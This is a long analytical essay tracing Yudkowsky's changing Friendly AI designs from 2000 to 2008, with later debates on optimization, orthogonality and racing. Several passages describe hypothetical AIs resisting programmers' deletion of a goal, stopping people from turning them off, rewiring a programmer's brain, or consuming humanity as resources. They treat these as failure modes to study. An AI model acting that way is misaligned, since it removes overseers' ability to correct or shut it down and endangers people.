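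Mailing-list messages from September 2000 confirm that he had changed his mind. Yudkowsky wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there is no "meaning of life". On 5 September, Hal Finney argued that people would have to direct an early AI because, like the programs of the day, it could not choose its own goals, and Yudkowsky agreed. Later that month, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) discussed an AI that does everything, from playing chess to rewriting its own code, for the sake of Friendliness. Friendliness is already the AI's main goal in this message, although in 2008 he remembered it as still being a contingency plan in 2001.

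### Goals that an AI can get wrong

The institute launched version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length text, on 15 June 2001. Its basic distinction is between supergoals, which an AI wants for their own sake, and subgoals, which it wants because they lead to something else. Getting into the car is a subgoal of driving to work, which is a subgoal of earning money.

The value of a subgoal depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to work. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI alone in a room during a thunderstorm wants to hear a loud noise. It has noticed that flashes of light come before loud noises, and it can make its monitor flash. It is 80 per cent sure that flashes cause noises, and if they do, it expects a flash to work 95 per cent of the time. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. If the noise is worth 100, flashing the monitor is worth about 76, minus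 a little for the effort. If the AI tries this and hears no thunder, it will lose confidence in its theory, and flashing will lose its value.

Nothing corrects a supergoal in this way. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. It predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it stops them, and only two if it doesn't. Stopping them therefore serves its current goals better. So a programmer who makes a mistake in a supergoal may not get a chance to fix it.

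Yudkowsky's solution was to have the AI treat its supergoals as beliefs that might be false. "Friendliness" would refer to something outside the AI's mind, as "the sky" does, and the AI's description of Friendliness would be its best theory so far. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The AI then has its own reason to seek corrections, because a better description would help it do what it is trying to do.

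If the AI's goal is to satisfy whatever its memory lists under "Friendliness", it can replace the list with something easier. If its goal is to satisfy the present list, it will resist its programmers' attempts to change the list. Yudkowsky wanted it to pursue whatever the list is an attempt to describe. It would then accept improvements but gain nothing by making the list easier to satisfy, because changing the description would not change what it describes.

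He warned that adding probabilities to an AI's goals would not by itself produce this attitude. A programmer could attach a number to each goal, let certain events raise or lower it, and call it a probability. But the AI might treat the numbers as the weight to give each goal, or start trying to cause the events that change them.

### One instruction, step by step

*Creating Friendly AI* illustrates the point with a programmer who tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy." The AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, the outcome depends on the AI's design.

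An AI with a fixed goal keeps pursuing it, because changing the goal would mean fewer copies. An AI told to make the programmer satisfied with its goals decides to rewire his brain so that he will be. A better version understands that the programmer's words are evidence of what a sane version of him wants, and agrees to change its goals, but by then it has already transformed the American Midwest. Only the last version checks with him before it acts.

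That version can be followed through in more detail with probabilities from a worked example elsewhere in the text. The utilities are invented.

1. The AI hears the instruction and guesses that making copies is Friendly. It gives this guess a probability of 90 per cent.
2. It considers acting at once. If making copies is worth 100 when the guess is right and −10,000 when it is wrong, the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −910.
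3. It considers asking first, at a cost of 1 for the delay. If it expects a correct answer and would drop the plan when told to, the expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 89. So it asks.
4. The programmer is horrified. The AI had expected him to object 90 per cent of the time if the plan was unFriendly, but only once in 10,000 times if it was Friendly. In 100,000 imaginary cases, he would object to 9,000 unFriendly plans and 9 Friendly ones. The probability that the plan is unFriendly rises from 10 per cent to 9,000 ÷ 9,009, or 99.9 per cent.
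5. The AI drops the plan, becomes more inclined to check next time, and asks him what he did mean.

The AI gives the programmer's answer in step 4 so much weight because it thinks he would hardly ever object by mistake. If he had said nothing, the AI's confidence in its plan would have risen slightly, to about 95 per cent, because it expects people to complain more reliably than they praise.

The safeguard works only while the AI has enough doubt. With these utilities, the AI will ask only if it sees more than a one in 10,000 chance that it is wrong. Acting without asking is fine if its confidence is justified, but the same faulty design that gave it the wrong goal could also have made it too confident, and the safeguard would then fail when the programmers most needed it.

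### Learning from the programmers' reasons

An AI that only collected its programmers' answers would inherit their mistakes, so Yudkowsky wanted it to learn why they gave those answers. If a programmer's judgement follows from a sound principle and a false belief about the world, the AI should keep the principle, correct the belief and work out the judgement again.

He imagines someone who wants an AI to give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P, claiming that they give 90 per cent of all mime performances. An AI that copied conclusions might learn to discriminate, but one that examined the reasoning could check who performs mime and find that the claim is false. It could also notice that the speaker felt the need to justify unequal treatment, which suggests that people normally expect equal treatment unless there is a relevant difference. By studying many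 such judgements, the AI would acquire the principles behind them, including some the programmers could not put into words.

The AI would scrutinize itself in the same way. Since fallible people wrote its code, it should work out what they were trying to achieve and rewrite the parts where they had failed. Yudkowsky wanted it to be able to adopt a better theory of Friendliness if somebody later wrote one called *Creating Friendlier AI*.

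This gives programmers a strong reason to be honest. If they say they are 99 per cent sure of things and turn out to be wrong one time in five, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as "80 per cent". A deliberate lie is worse because it casts doubt on everything else they have told the AI, including the assurance that it can trust them. Programmers cannot restore the AI's trust with more assurances, because liars would offer those too.

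The plan also partly solved a problem that had defeated the 1998 design, which gave the AI no way to recognise the right morality when it found it. Now the AI could test its ideas against human judgements. But it would have to tell good human reasons from bad ones, and it could learn to do this only from humans. Yudkowsky accepted this circularity. The AI would judge each part of its moral outlook by the whole, as he thought human philosophers do, and would distrust any principle supported only by itself. This would make it stable without an objective morality, though he added, "I'll take that if I can get it".

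He was also answering his own 1996 argument that each goal must be justified by another, until the chain ends in a goal that justifies itself. In 2001 he wrote that if no goal meets this requirement, there is also no reason to impose it. He said he had relied entirely on the possibility of an objective morality for at least one or two years. He had to give this up when he realized that an AI might need some starting material from programmers to find even an objective morality. He does not mention Atkins or the wish to live in this explanation, though both are very important in his 2008 account.

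Yudkowsky's final definition of Friendliness rests on what human beings have in common. He reasoned that selfish wishes largely cancel out across humanity, since each person wants the advantage for someone different, while a shared concern for fairness adds up. If one child wants a whole chocolate bar and another wants to split it equally, giving the first child three-quarters would be halfway between their demands, but it would not be fair. Yudkowsky likewise thought that a few people who each claimed the whole Solar System should not get a larger share because they asked for it.

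The example is persuasive because we already agree about the chocolate. People also share less attractive tendencies, such as favouring their own group, and these may not cancel out if one group is much larger than the others. Yudkowsky expected the AI to reject such tendencies when it examined its own principles. It could do so only if it started with enough good principles and gave them enough weight, and the text offers no proof that programmers would manage this. He concluded that such an AI could handle any moral problem a human could, but called this conclusion "very tentative".

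### Why an AI need not be selfish

People who doubted the project often told Yudkowsky that any intelligent being would eventually put itself first. He replied that selfishness is a product of evolution. Natural selection has mostly favoured organisms that looked after themselves and their relatives, so humans have similar goals, but each person's goals centre on that person. An AI will not have this self-centredness unless something puts it there, so nobody has to remove it.

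An AI could still take care of itself. If it broke a toe while crossing a room, it could keep weight off the toe because it would need to cross other rooms later. It could do this without feeling pain or caring about the toe for its own sake. Yudkowsky compared this to how he regarded his computer, which he needed for many of his plans but did not care about in itself.

This explains why we should not assume that an AI will be greedy or vengeful. But a lack of selfishness protects people only if the AI's main goal already does, since even an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from turning it off.

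The argument also assumes that programmers design the mind piece by piece. Developers of language models instead train them on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who want to survive, win or take revenge. Such a model could learn to act selfishly by imitation, without having evolved.

### The plan he did not change

*Creating Friendly AI* recommends caution in engineering. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, the designers of an AI should assume that it will become superintelligent within weeks or hours, gain control of nanotechnology and leave them no chance to correct a fatal mistake.

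Yudkowsky did not apply this caution to his own schedule. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how in 2001 he saw Friendly AI as insurance against "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This made it easier to admit doubts about his old theory, because the project would still have a plan if the theory was wrong. He could allow a 10 per cent chance that he was wrong, and later 20 per cent, but each step was small enough for him to find new arguments for what he already wanted to do.

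He dropped the open-source project of 1999, but he still believed that time was short, that the institute should start coding as soon as it had the money, and that it should publish everything. He had not yet read how the physicist Leó Szilárd argued with Enrico Fermi over whether to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. He also repeated his old arguments against banning or regulating dangerous technologies. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* is consistent with this recollection. It marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus.

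Even a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence would not act on the moral truth could have been enough to stop him. In the earlier example, where success was worth 100 and failure was worth −1,000, building one made sense only if the chance of success was more than about 91 per cent. At 90 per cent, the expected utility is 90 − 100 = −10, and at 80 per cent it is 80 − 200 = −120.

A fallback morality can rescue the plan if it works. Let f be the chance that it prevents the loss, leaving an outcome worth 0. At 80 per cent, the expected utility becomes

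80 − 200 × (1 − f)

which is positive only if f is above 60 per cent. The case for going ahead therefore depended on a design that nobody had built or tested. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected people to be building research versions within a year or two.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he should have stopped completely, set aside every belief that rested on the old assumption, and started again. He had accepted for the first time that AI could be dangerous, which should have greatly changed a strategy designed to get any superintelligence as fast as possible. He blamed the fact that he had changed his mind gradually, without a single shock big enough to make him reconsider everything. In 2002 he still thought the 1997 plan might have worked.

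In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error. He was responding to the claim in *Creating Friendly AI* that regulations passed by Congress would probably be "completely unworkable". He also suggested that an AI should instead pursue human happiness, which experts would teach it to recognise in faces, voices and body language.

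On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky replied that an AI could satisfy this goal with a drug that causes euphoria, or by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work well until it had the power to do either. An AI capable of making the mannequins would surely know that they were not people, but that knowledge would not change what it did unless its goal depended on the distinction.

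The reply is a serious objection to Hibbard's goal but does not answer his political argument. No law can make an AI safe by requiring a design that does not exist. But a government could stop people from building an AI until such a design existed, and the institute had no comparable way to restrain its competitors.

### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004) set a new target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposing that an AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. He thought this was only one part of the problem, and that the hardest part was giving an AI any goal at all that it could pursue without accidentally wiping out humanity. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces.

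He explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, since he would have chosen box B if he had known. He applies this idea to all of humanity and asks the AI to estimate "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together.

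The condition about better people covers wishes we would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified by the murder once his hatred faded, the AI should not count the murder as part of his volition. Yudkowsky thought people should not discount one another's wishes in this way, because they are bad at predicting what their friends would come to want and too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good.

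"Coherent" means that the AI should act where people's improved wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our selves in the very distant future would adore cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand now. This is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a good reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

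In the 2004 design, the superintelligence still does most of the moral thinking, as it did in the one Yudkowsky announced in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998). But it now has to study people instead of looking for a truth that might have nothing to do with them.

| Year | Where the AI's values come from | If no objective morality exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | The AI deduces them, and programmers supply none | The AI stops doing anything once it is certain that all goals have zero value |
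| 2000 | An objective morality, or default goals from the programmers if there is none | The AI follows the default goals |
| 2001 | The programmers' judgements and the reasons behind them, corrected by the AI | The AI continues to develop a morality based on what humans have in common |
| 2004 | What humanity would want if it knew more and had grown up further together | The target is unchanged, but the AI must stop safely if human wishes are too chaotic |

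The 2004 proposal still needs programmers to make moral choices. They have to decide whose minds the AI examines, how much to idealize them, and how to weigh a strong wish against a popular one. Yudkowsky wanted humanity's improved wishes to be able to revise or replace the procedure. But the first version of the procedure determines what those wishes are, so two teams that made different choices at the start could get different answers.

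In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered the new theory an improvement. He had complained that the institute used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and he thought it had now removed this ambiguity. He still objected that it paid too little attention to politics before the Singularity. The proposal would give everyone's wishes some influence over a finished AI, but it left the decision to build one and turn it on to whoever could do so first.

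## Intelligence as steering the future, and the decision to stop building

In 2001 Yudkowsky recommended Friendly AI as a precaution. He argued that programmers who didn't know whether one design would be benevolent should choose another that they knew would be. But he did not claim to know that a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalls that a more general idea of what intelligence does convinced him that it could. He got the idea from trying to write a science-fiction story.

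### Two cases and a plot device

While writing "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" in 2002, Yudkowsky thought a great deal about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He saw natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. Natural selection has no foresight and tests each variation by letting real organisms live or die, whereas a person can imagine a plan, see that it would fail and never try it. In 2008 he still considers this contrast important, but he compares thinking only in terms of these two cases to believing that every fruit is an apple or a strawberry.

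With so few cases, Yudkowsky found it hard to picture a mind that was not roughly human. After he put a draft of the chapter online, Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked very similar to his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and replied that human engineers probably could not build one, because they would not understand it while putting it together. He now regards that reply as an excuse. People suppose that a flying machine needs feathers until they understand flight well enough to build one in many shapes.

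The story contained a device that was neither a mind nor a product of evolution. It worked by an imaginary physical effect that reached back in time. If the effect guaranteed an event C, it also had to guarantee B, which leads to C, and A, which leads to B. Because this was fiction, Yudkowsky felt free to work out the logic without asking whether such a thing could exist. Comparing minds, evolution and the device, he concluded that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", which is what he means by an optimization process.

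Many of the 71 definitions of intelligence that the AI researcher Shane Legg had collected mention goals or problems. Steering the future may sound like a roundabout way of saying that intelligence achieves goals, but Yudkowsky thinks the word "goal" makes people imagine someone who wants something. It then seems natural to ask whether an AI would have the wisdom to choose better goals, or would realize that its goals were not what its programmers had meant. Nobody would ask this about the device in the story, which only makes some futures happen and others not.

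### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky did not reveal the plot, but he referred readers to a similar device, the Outcome Pump, from his November 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. To its owner, the outcome simply seems to happen.

The owner can also make some outcomes more likely than others. Suppose the pump resets time with 99 per cent probability if a coin lands heads and 1 per cent probability if it lands tails. On average, it lets one in 100 heads stand, compared with 99 in 100 tails, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

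In the post, the owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has a Regret Button that almost always resets time when pressed, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can press it.

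The owner could have ruled out explosions, but then the mother might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. The owner wants her alive, unburned and not terrified. They would let the family dog die to save her but would rather save both. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can list all such conditions in advance and concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

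In May 2024 he added a note to the post because people were citing the post as proof that he had once expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He denies having expected this and points out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. The post concerns how much information a goal has to contain before we would be happy with whatever achieves it. An AI might know all of that information about human beings without its goal containing any of it.

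Whether the gas main explodes depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters would bring the mother out in one case in ten, and the gas main would explode and throw her farther in one case in a million. If the pump only reset time whenever she was still inside, rescues would outnumber explosions by 100,000 to 1. An explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the pump's settings favour it by more than that ratio. The same wish would therefore kill her if the pump were strong, but would usually get her rescued, as the owner hoped, if it were weak.

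### Measuring optimization in bits

Two days before the first of the autobiographical essays, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, suggested a way to measure this kind of strength:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by how strongly the process favours them.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would do as well.
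4. Divide 1 by this chance and take the logarithm to base 2.

In symbols,

bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 is worth 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each further bit halves the size of the target, so an outcome in the best one in a million is worth about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which someone achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so this is worth 2 bits. If we use probabilities instead of counts, a rescue from the burning building is worth about 3.3 bits and the explosion about 20.

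The result depends on what we mean by a random pick. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that nobody has said exactly what "a million random tries" are. Take a lock with 10,000 combinations. Opening it is worth 13.3 bits if all combinations are equally likely. But if half of all owners never change the factory setting of 0000, trying that first opens half the locks, and the same success is worth only 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore adds a default, such as what we would expect to happen if the agent did nothing. The number of bits then measures how much the agent improved on that default, so people who choose different defaults will get different numbers.

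The measure also ignores effort. A burglar who tries all 10,000 combinations gets the same score as a locksmith who needs only one attempt. Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing the optimization by the resources used, and calls intelligence "efficient optimization". Natural selection produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build, but it is stupid by this standard because it needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time.

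A month later he repeated the proposal in *Measuring Optimization Power*, and Robin Hanson asked what distinguished this from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that by intelligence he meant efficient optimization across many fields, not a number of bits in one arbitrary field. This is only a partial answer, since money works in many fields too. But a machine's danger to us depends on what it can bring about, however it does it. *Optimization* makes this point about people who say that a mechanical AI is "not really intelligent", since they would still die if it wiped out humanity.

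### Power without a purpose

None of the four steps involves asking whether an outcome is good. A chess program that can find the best move can find the worst one just as well if someone reverses the sign of its scores.

Yudkowsky now pictured a superintelligence in the same way. It takes in information, predicts what would follow from each action open to it, and uses a utility function to choose between the predictions. Suppose it controls some buildings and predicts the following results:

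| Action | Paperclips made | Patients cured |
|---|---|---|
| Use them all as factories | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Use half as factories and half as hospitals | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Use them all as hospitals | 0 | 5,000 |

The AI chooses the first action if its utility function counts paperclips and the last if it counts patients. A more intelligent AI would predict the numbers more accurately and think of better actions, but its intelligence would not determine which column it counts. This is the reasoning behind the orthogonality thesis, and it left Yudkowsky with no reason to expect an AI to be moral just because it was powerful.

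The picture depends on being able to change the utility function and leave everything else alone. Programmers can do this with a chess program, but no single line of code contains a language model's values. The study that trained GPT-4o on insecure code also suggests that the model's skills and values affect each other. Some kinds of mind may therefore be hard to combine with some goals, but the old plan was safe only if nobody could build a superintelligence like the one in the table.

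### What the 1997 design would have done

Yudkowsky then looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and decided that it would "definitely, no two ways about it, pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, which he describes as "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He gives no derivation, and one commenter complained that he had not connected the new idea to this verdict. His description of the Interim Goal System in 1999 makes it possible to fill in the steps:

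1. The AI has a goal about which it knows only that its value is not zero.
2. It cannot pursue this goal directly, so it looks for things that would help with almost any goal, such as computers and energy.
3. More of these things would help more, so it converts all the matter it can get into them.
4. Human beings are made of useful matter and live on a planet full of it, and the design contains no instruction to spare them.
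5. The AI would begin to use its tools only when it discovered the real goal. If there is no such goal, or if the AI cannot recognise it, that moment never comes.

Step 2 is plausible because some things are useful for nearly any purpose. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with superconducting cables. We could tell that the cables were an excellent way to carry electricity without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for.

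Strong doubt that life has a meaning would not have stopped the AI from collecting tools either. Yudkowsky had earlier calculated that even a one in a billion chance of a meaning was reason enough to continue.

"Definitely" is too strong. An AI that doesn't know its goal has some reason to keep things it cannot replace, in case the goal turns out to concern them. It might spare humanity for this reason, or it might decide that a detailed record of us was enough, or that the goal was just as likely to require our absence. The design gives it no reason to prefer any of these conclusions, so our survival would have been a matter of luck. Yudkowsky himself limits the verdict to what the design would have done "to the extent it was coherent enough to be talked about", and he had no working program. An attempt to build it in 1997 would most likely have produced a program that did very little.

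### Is every mind a utility maximizer?

A commenter called Roko objected that Yudkowsky had become too enthusiastic about optimization processes, since not every mind is a utility maximizer. He imagined a universe with two states, A and B, and a program that switches back and forth between them forever. A utility maximizer would stay in whichever state had the higher utility, so no preference between the two states explains what the program does.

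Legg replied with a utility function that gives 1 to a history in which A and B alternate and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that he had meant utility functions that rank states of the universe. If they may rank whole histories, every agent, and even a stone rolling down a hill, is trivially a utility maximizer, because we can give a 1 to the history of whatever it does from beginning to end and a 0 to every other history.

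Another commenter, Carl, asked who had ever proposed ranking only momentary states. Pleasure takes time, so even someone who values only pleasure has to value histories. Legg added that any textbook on reinforcement learning defines utility over histories. They were right about the usual practice, but Roko's difficulty remains. If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, we can't predict anything about a superintelligence from the claim that it will maximize one.

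Hanson had made a similar point in the comments on *Optimization*, where he wrote that we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences. Yudkowsky replied that we should call something an optimizer only when our beliefs about its preferences help us predict what it will do. He explains this further in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. If 30 flips produce a random-looking sequence, someone could say that the coin preferred exactly that sequence, but describing the preference would take 30 bits, as many as listing the flips. By contrast, an opponent of the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

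By this test, Roko's program is not an optimizer in any useful sense, because "it alternates" already fully describes it. The test also gives content to the claim about superintelligence, which now means that we could predict where such a mind would take the world more easily than how it would get there.

In his answer to Roko, Yudkowsky stood by the insight but agreed that not all minds are good optimizers. He did not regard humans as utility maximizers, and he thought some aims, such as preserving people's self-determination, were hard to express in those terms.

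Roko had also seen no evidence that minds become utility maximizers when they modify themselves. The usual argument that they would starts from circular preferences, like those of the donor with the three charities. No utility function fits such preferences, and someone who holds them can lose money and get nothing in return. A mind that could rewrite itself would therefore have a reason to remove the circularity.

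But some preferences only look circular. A commenter on *Optimization* imagined a jailer who comes by every few hours and offers a prisoner food, water or a good book. A sensible prisoner will not choose the same thing each time. Once we account for the prisoner's earlier choices, the inconsistency disappears, and so does the pressure to change.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, concluded more generally in a 2018 Less Wrong post that a superintelligence can avoid wasteful inconsistency without pursuing goals in the sense that worries people, because a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour. Someone who expects it to seize the world's resources needs a further premise, such as that its utility function is fairly simple and concerns the state of the world more than the AI's own conduct.

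This question was still open in 2021, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo wanted to know, in a transcribed conversation with Yudkowsky, what Yudkowsky meant by utility functions. Ngo has also criticized some researchers on the other side, who describe a mind as a collection of "shards", or separate learned drives. In *ricraz's Shortform*, he says they are so determined to reject the idea of a rational maximizer that they ignore how rational agents might emerge from such drives. For example, he says, ordinary human concerns such as caring about other people's welfare can combine into something strongly utilitarian. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable language models have fewer circular preferences is some evidence for such a tendency, though it comes from the models' answers to questions and not from any changes they made to themselves.

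Roko's other doubt was about concepts. A car designer can describe every important feature of the finished car, but people who start an intelligence explosion cannot describe the resulting world. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would mostly find new ways to achieve old goals, as people now light their homes using heat from deep underground that candle makers never suspected was there. He conceded that an AI might have to restate its final values when its concepts changed. This is a serious concession, because the AI could incorrectly restate a value that the programmers got right.

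All this makes it less certain that a superintelligence would have one fixed goal and pursue it to the extreme. But it does little to support the belief Yudkowsky was giving up, that a superintelligence would be good by nature. A mind with many conflicting drives, or one that cares about its own conduct, still needs some source for its morality, and skill at steering the future does not provide one.

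### "I'm not ready"

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes what Yudkowsky did next. He had once persuaded another would-be AI builder to take Friendly AI seriously, and the man had lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought that saying the same of himself would exaggerate his importance. He also refused to take comfort in having had no code to run, since he had fully intended to write and run it.

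Yudkowsky decided that he had to stop building and say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet." He found these words hard to say in the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims to build machines that can handle nearly any intellectual task. People there respected those who had code, or who at least claimed to be ready to write some. He knew of nobody else who intended to build an AGI, admitted not knowing how, and was trying to find out what was missing.

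Yudkowsky sums up the lesson as "Nature was allowed to kill me." He argues that what happens when someone turns on an AI depends on the AI, however careful its makers were and however good their reasons seemed. A project can be better than all the others and still fail. Ignorance does not protect its makers either. When he told people how small a target they had to hit, they asked how he could be sure that they wouldn't win the lottery. He concluded that only one rule could have saved his younger self: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

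A commenter named billswift replied that even the best possible course of action can kill you, so all anyone can do is improve the odds. This is a fair objection to the rule, because waiting for certainty makes sense only if waiting is itself fairly safe. A surgeon whose patient will die within the hour cannot wait until she knows the operation is safe.

However, once Yudkowsky saw that his design had almost no chance of success, the earlier comparison between building now and waiting was enough to justify stopping, without a special rule. The rule is still useful to someone who tends to overestimate that chance, as he did for six years.

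Stopping also raised the question of whether AI was the right project. One commenter quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organizations work on enhancing human intelligence. He offered his ideas to anyone who could provide at least $100 million a year. He did not expect anyone to do so, and said this was why his institute worked on AI.

### Caution and racing

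Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised the main practical objection in the comments on the essay. He understood Yudkowsky's plan to be to solve Friendliness first and then build a powerful AGI. Legg thought anyone who tried this without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so somebody else would probably build it first.

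Yudkowsky rejected the division into two stages. He said that Friendly AI problems are AGI problems for which many possible solutions are unstable, and that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He had already solved a handful of basic problems, but other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He compared the task to a "sheer blank wall" that people either get over or don't, however much time they have, and said that those who kept looking at their rivals would never see it clearly.

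His first point partly supports Legg. If safety is inseparable from the rest of the design, nobody can finish the safety work without it. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant to develop both together and would refuse to turn on anything he did not understand. That answers the worry about missing something important, but another project could still finish first.

Legg repeated that worry. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to affect the future of humanity because it was small and was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers he talked to thought the whole idea of AGI safety was "nuts". If someone was going to turn on a superintelligence, he would rather it was one that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would. He proposed making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since the first was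 probably the one that mattered.

Vladimir Nesov, whose reply several readers took for Yudkowsky's, argued that there was no such middle ground. He compared last-minute safety work to guessing a 150-bit secret key. Someone who has found the first 100 bits still has 2⁵⁰ possibilities left. Finding ten more leaves 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, so a correct guess is about a thousand times more likely but still hopeless. He thought a design that people *knew* had a 1 per cent chance of working would be worth using if the alternative was almost certain doom, but he doubted that anyone would learn this by adding precautions to a design they did not understand.

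Carl Shulman, who studies risks to humanity's survival, took a position between the two. He said that the argument for cutting back on precautions to beat a more reckless competitor "is not wrong", but that it goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. His point is easy to check with a formula. Let r be the chance that a careful team finishes first, s the chance that its AI is safe if it does, and t the chance that a rival's AI is safe. The chance of a good outcome is

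r × s + (1 − r) × t

Suppose t is 0.05. If the team takes its time, r is 0.1 and s is 0.8, and the chance of a good outcome is 12.5 per cent. If it hurries, r rises to 0.4 and s falls to 0.3, and the chance is 15 per cent, so it should hurry. But if s is really 0.2 when the team hurries, the chance is only 11 per cent. The team would therefore make the wrong decision if it overestimated s by ten percentage points, and people who want to build something are likely to make that error. If Yudkowsky is right about the wall, s is close to zero for a team that hurries, and the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

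The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether partial work on safety gives partial protection. Neither side had much evidence. A nearly correct secret key is useless, but most engineering tolerates some error, and a bridge with a few faults may carry traffic for years. One commenter, Tim Tyler, thought it common sense that the future held a range of better and worse outcomes, not just pass or fail. Another, homunq, expected researchers to build a long series of slightly more intelligent machines and to learn from many small mistakes along the way before they could make a fatal one. On that view, Legg's approach is reasonable. If an AI can instead go from harmless to unstoppable in a few days, people may learn too little from the early mistakes, and Yudkowsky's approach looks better.

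Ben Goertzel, whose team was developing an AGI design called OpenCogPrime, saw less of a conflict. Yudkowsky seemed to him to be describing ordinary theoretical research, which many academics did. He doubted that theory alone would produce a great breakthrough, but he thought that if a practical project produced one, people who had thought deeply about safety would be well placed to guide the next steps. Yudkowsky answered that the theorists he knew of no longer expected to build an AGI at the end of their work.

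He did not take up Goertzel's other suggestion, which is a good answer to Legg because a small group doesn't have to finish first if whoever does is willing to use its results. Nesov also allowed that the leading project would become a Friendly AI project if it let a safety team work on its design before turning it on. This makes persuasion as important as mathematics, because researchers who stop building prevent only their own mistakes. If a single AI can kill everyone, they could still be killed by one that someone else builds.

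Some readers thought Yudkowsky was asking for the impossible. Samantha Atkins asked whether anyone could ever be 100 per cent certain that an AGI would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky said he did not require certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant in the design, and a mathematical proof that the AI would have this property when it started, provided its hardware worked correctly. He also wanted a theory of what the AI would try to prove before it changed itself. He could not imagine surviving with less, and he thought no lower standard would force people to think about the problem properly.

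He based his remaining hope on his own history. Another commenter, Yvain, had said that he must have great contempt for his competitors if he expected to beat them when they were going at full speed and he was not. Yudkowsky answered that there is "an upper bound on how smart you can be, and still be that stupid". In 2002, he had finished "Levels of Organization" less than four months before he gave up his plans. He hoped that anyone else clever enough to be dangerous would also soon see the danger and slow down.

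One case is very little evidence for a general rule. A later commenter, William Quixote, pointed out that intelligent people can knowingly accept risks to others, as he thought oil executives do, and that an institution can push someone to act against their own values. Legg is something of a counterexample, since he was plainly aware of the danger in 2008 and still helped to start an AI company. Companies have since built powerful AI systems without the proof that Yudkowsky asked for, much as Legg predicted, though this doesn't show that partial precautions will be enough for a superintelligence.

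## How the essays explain the error, and whether the records agree

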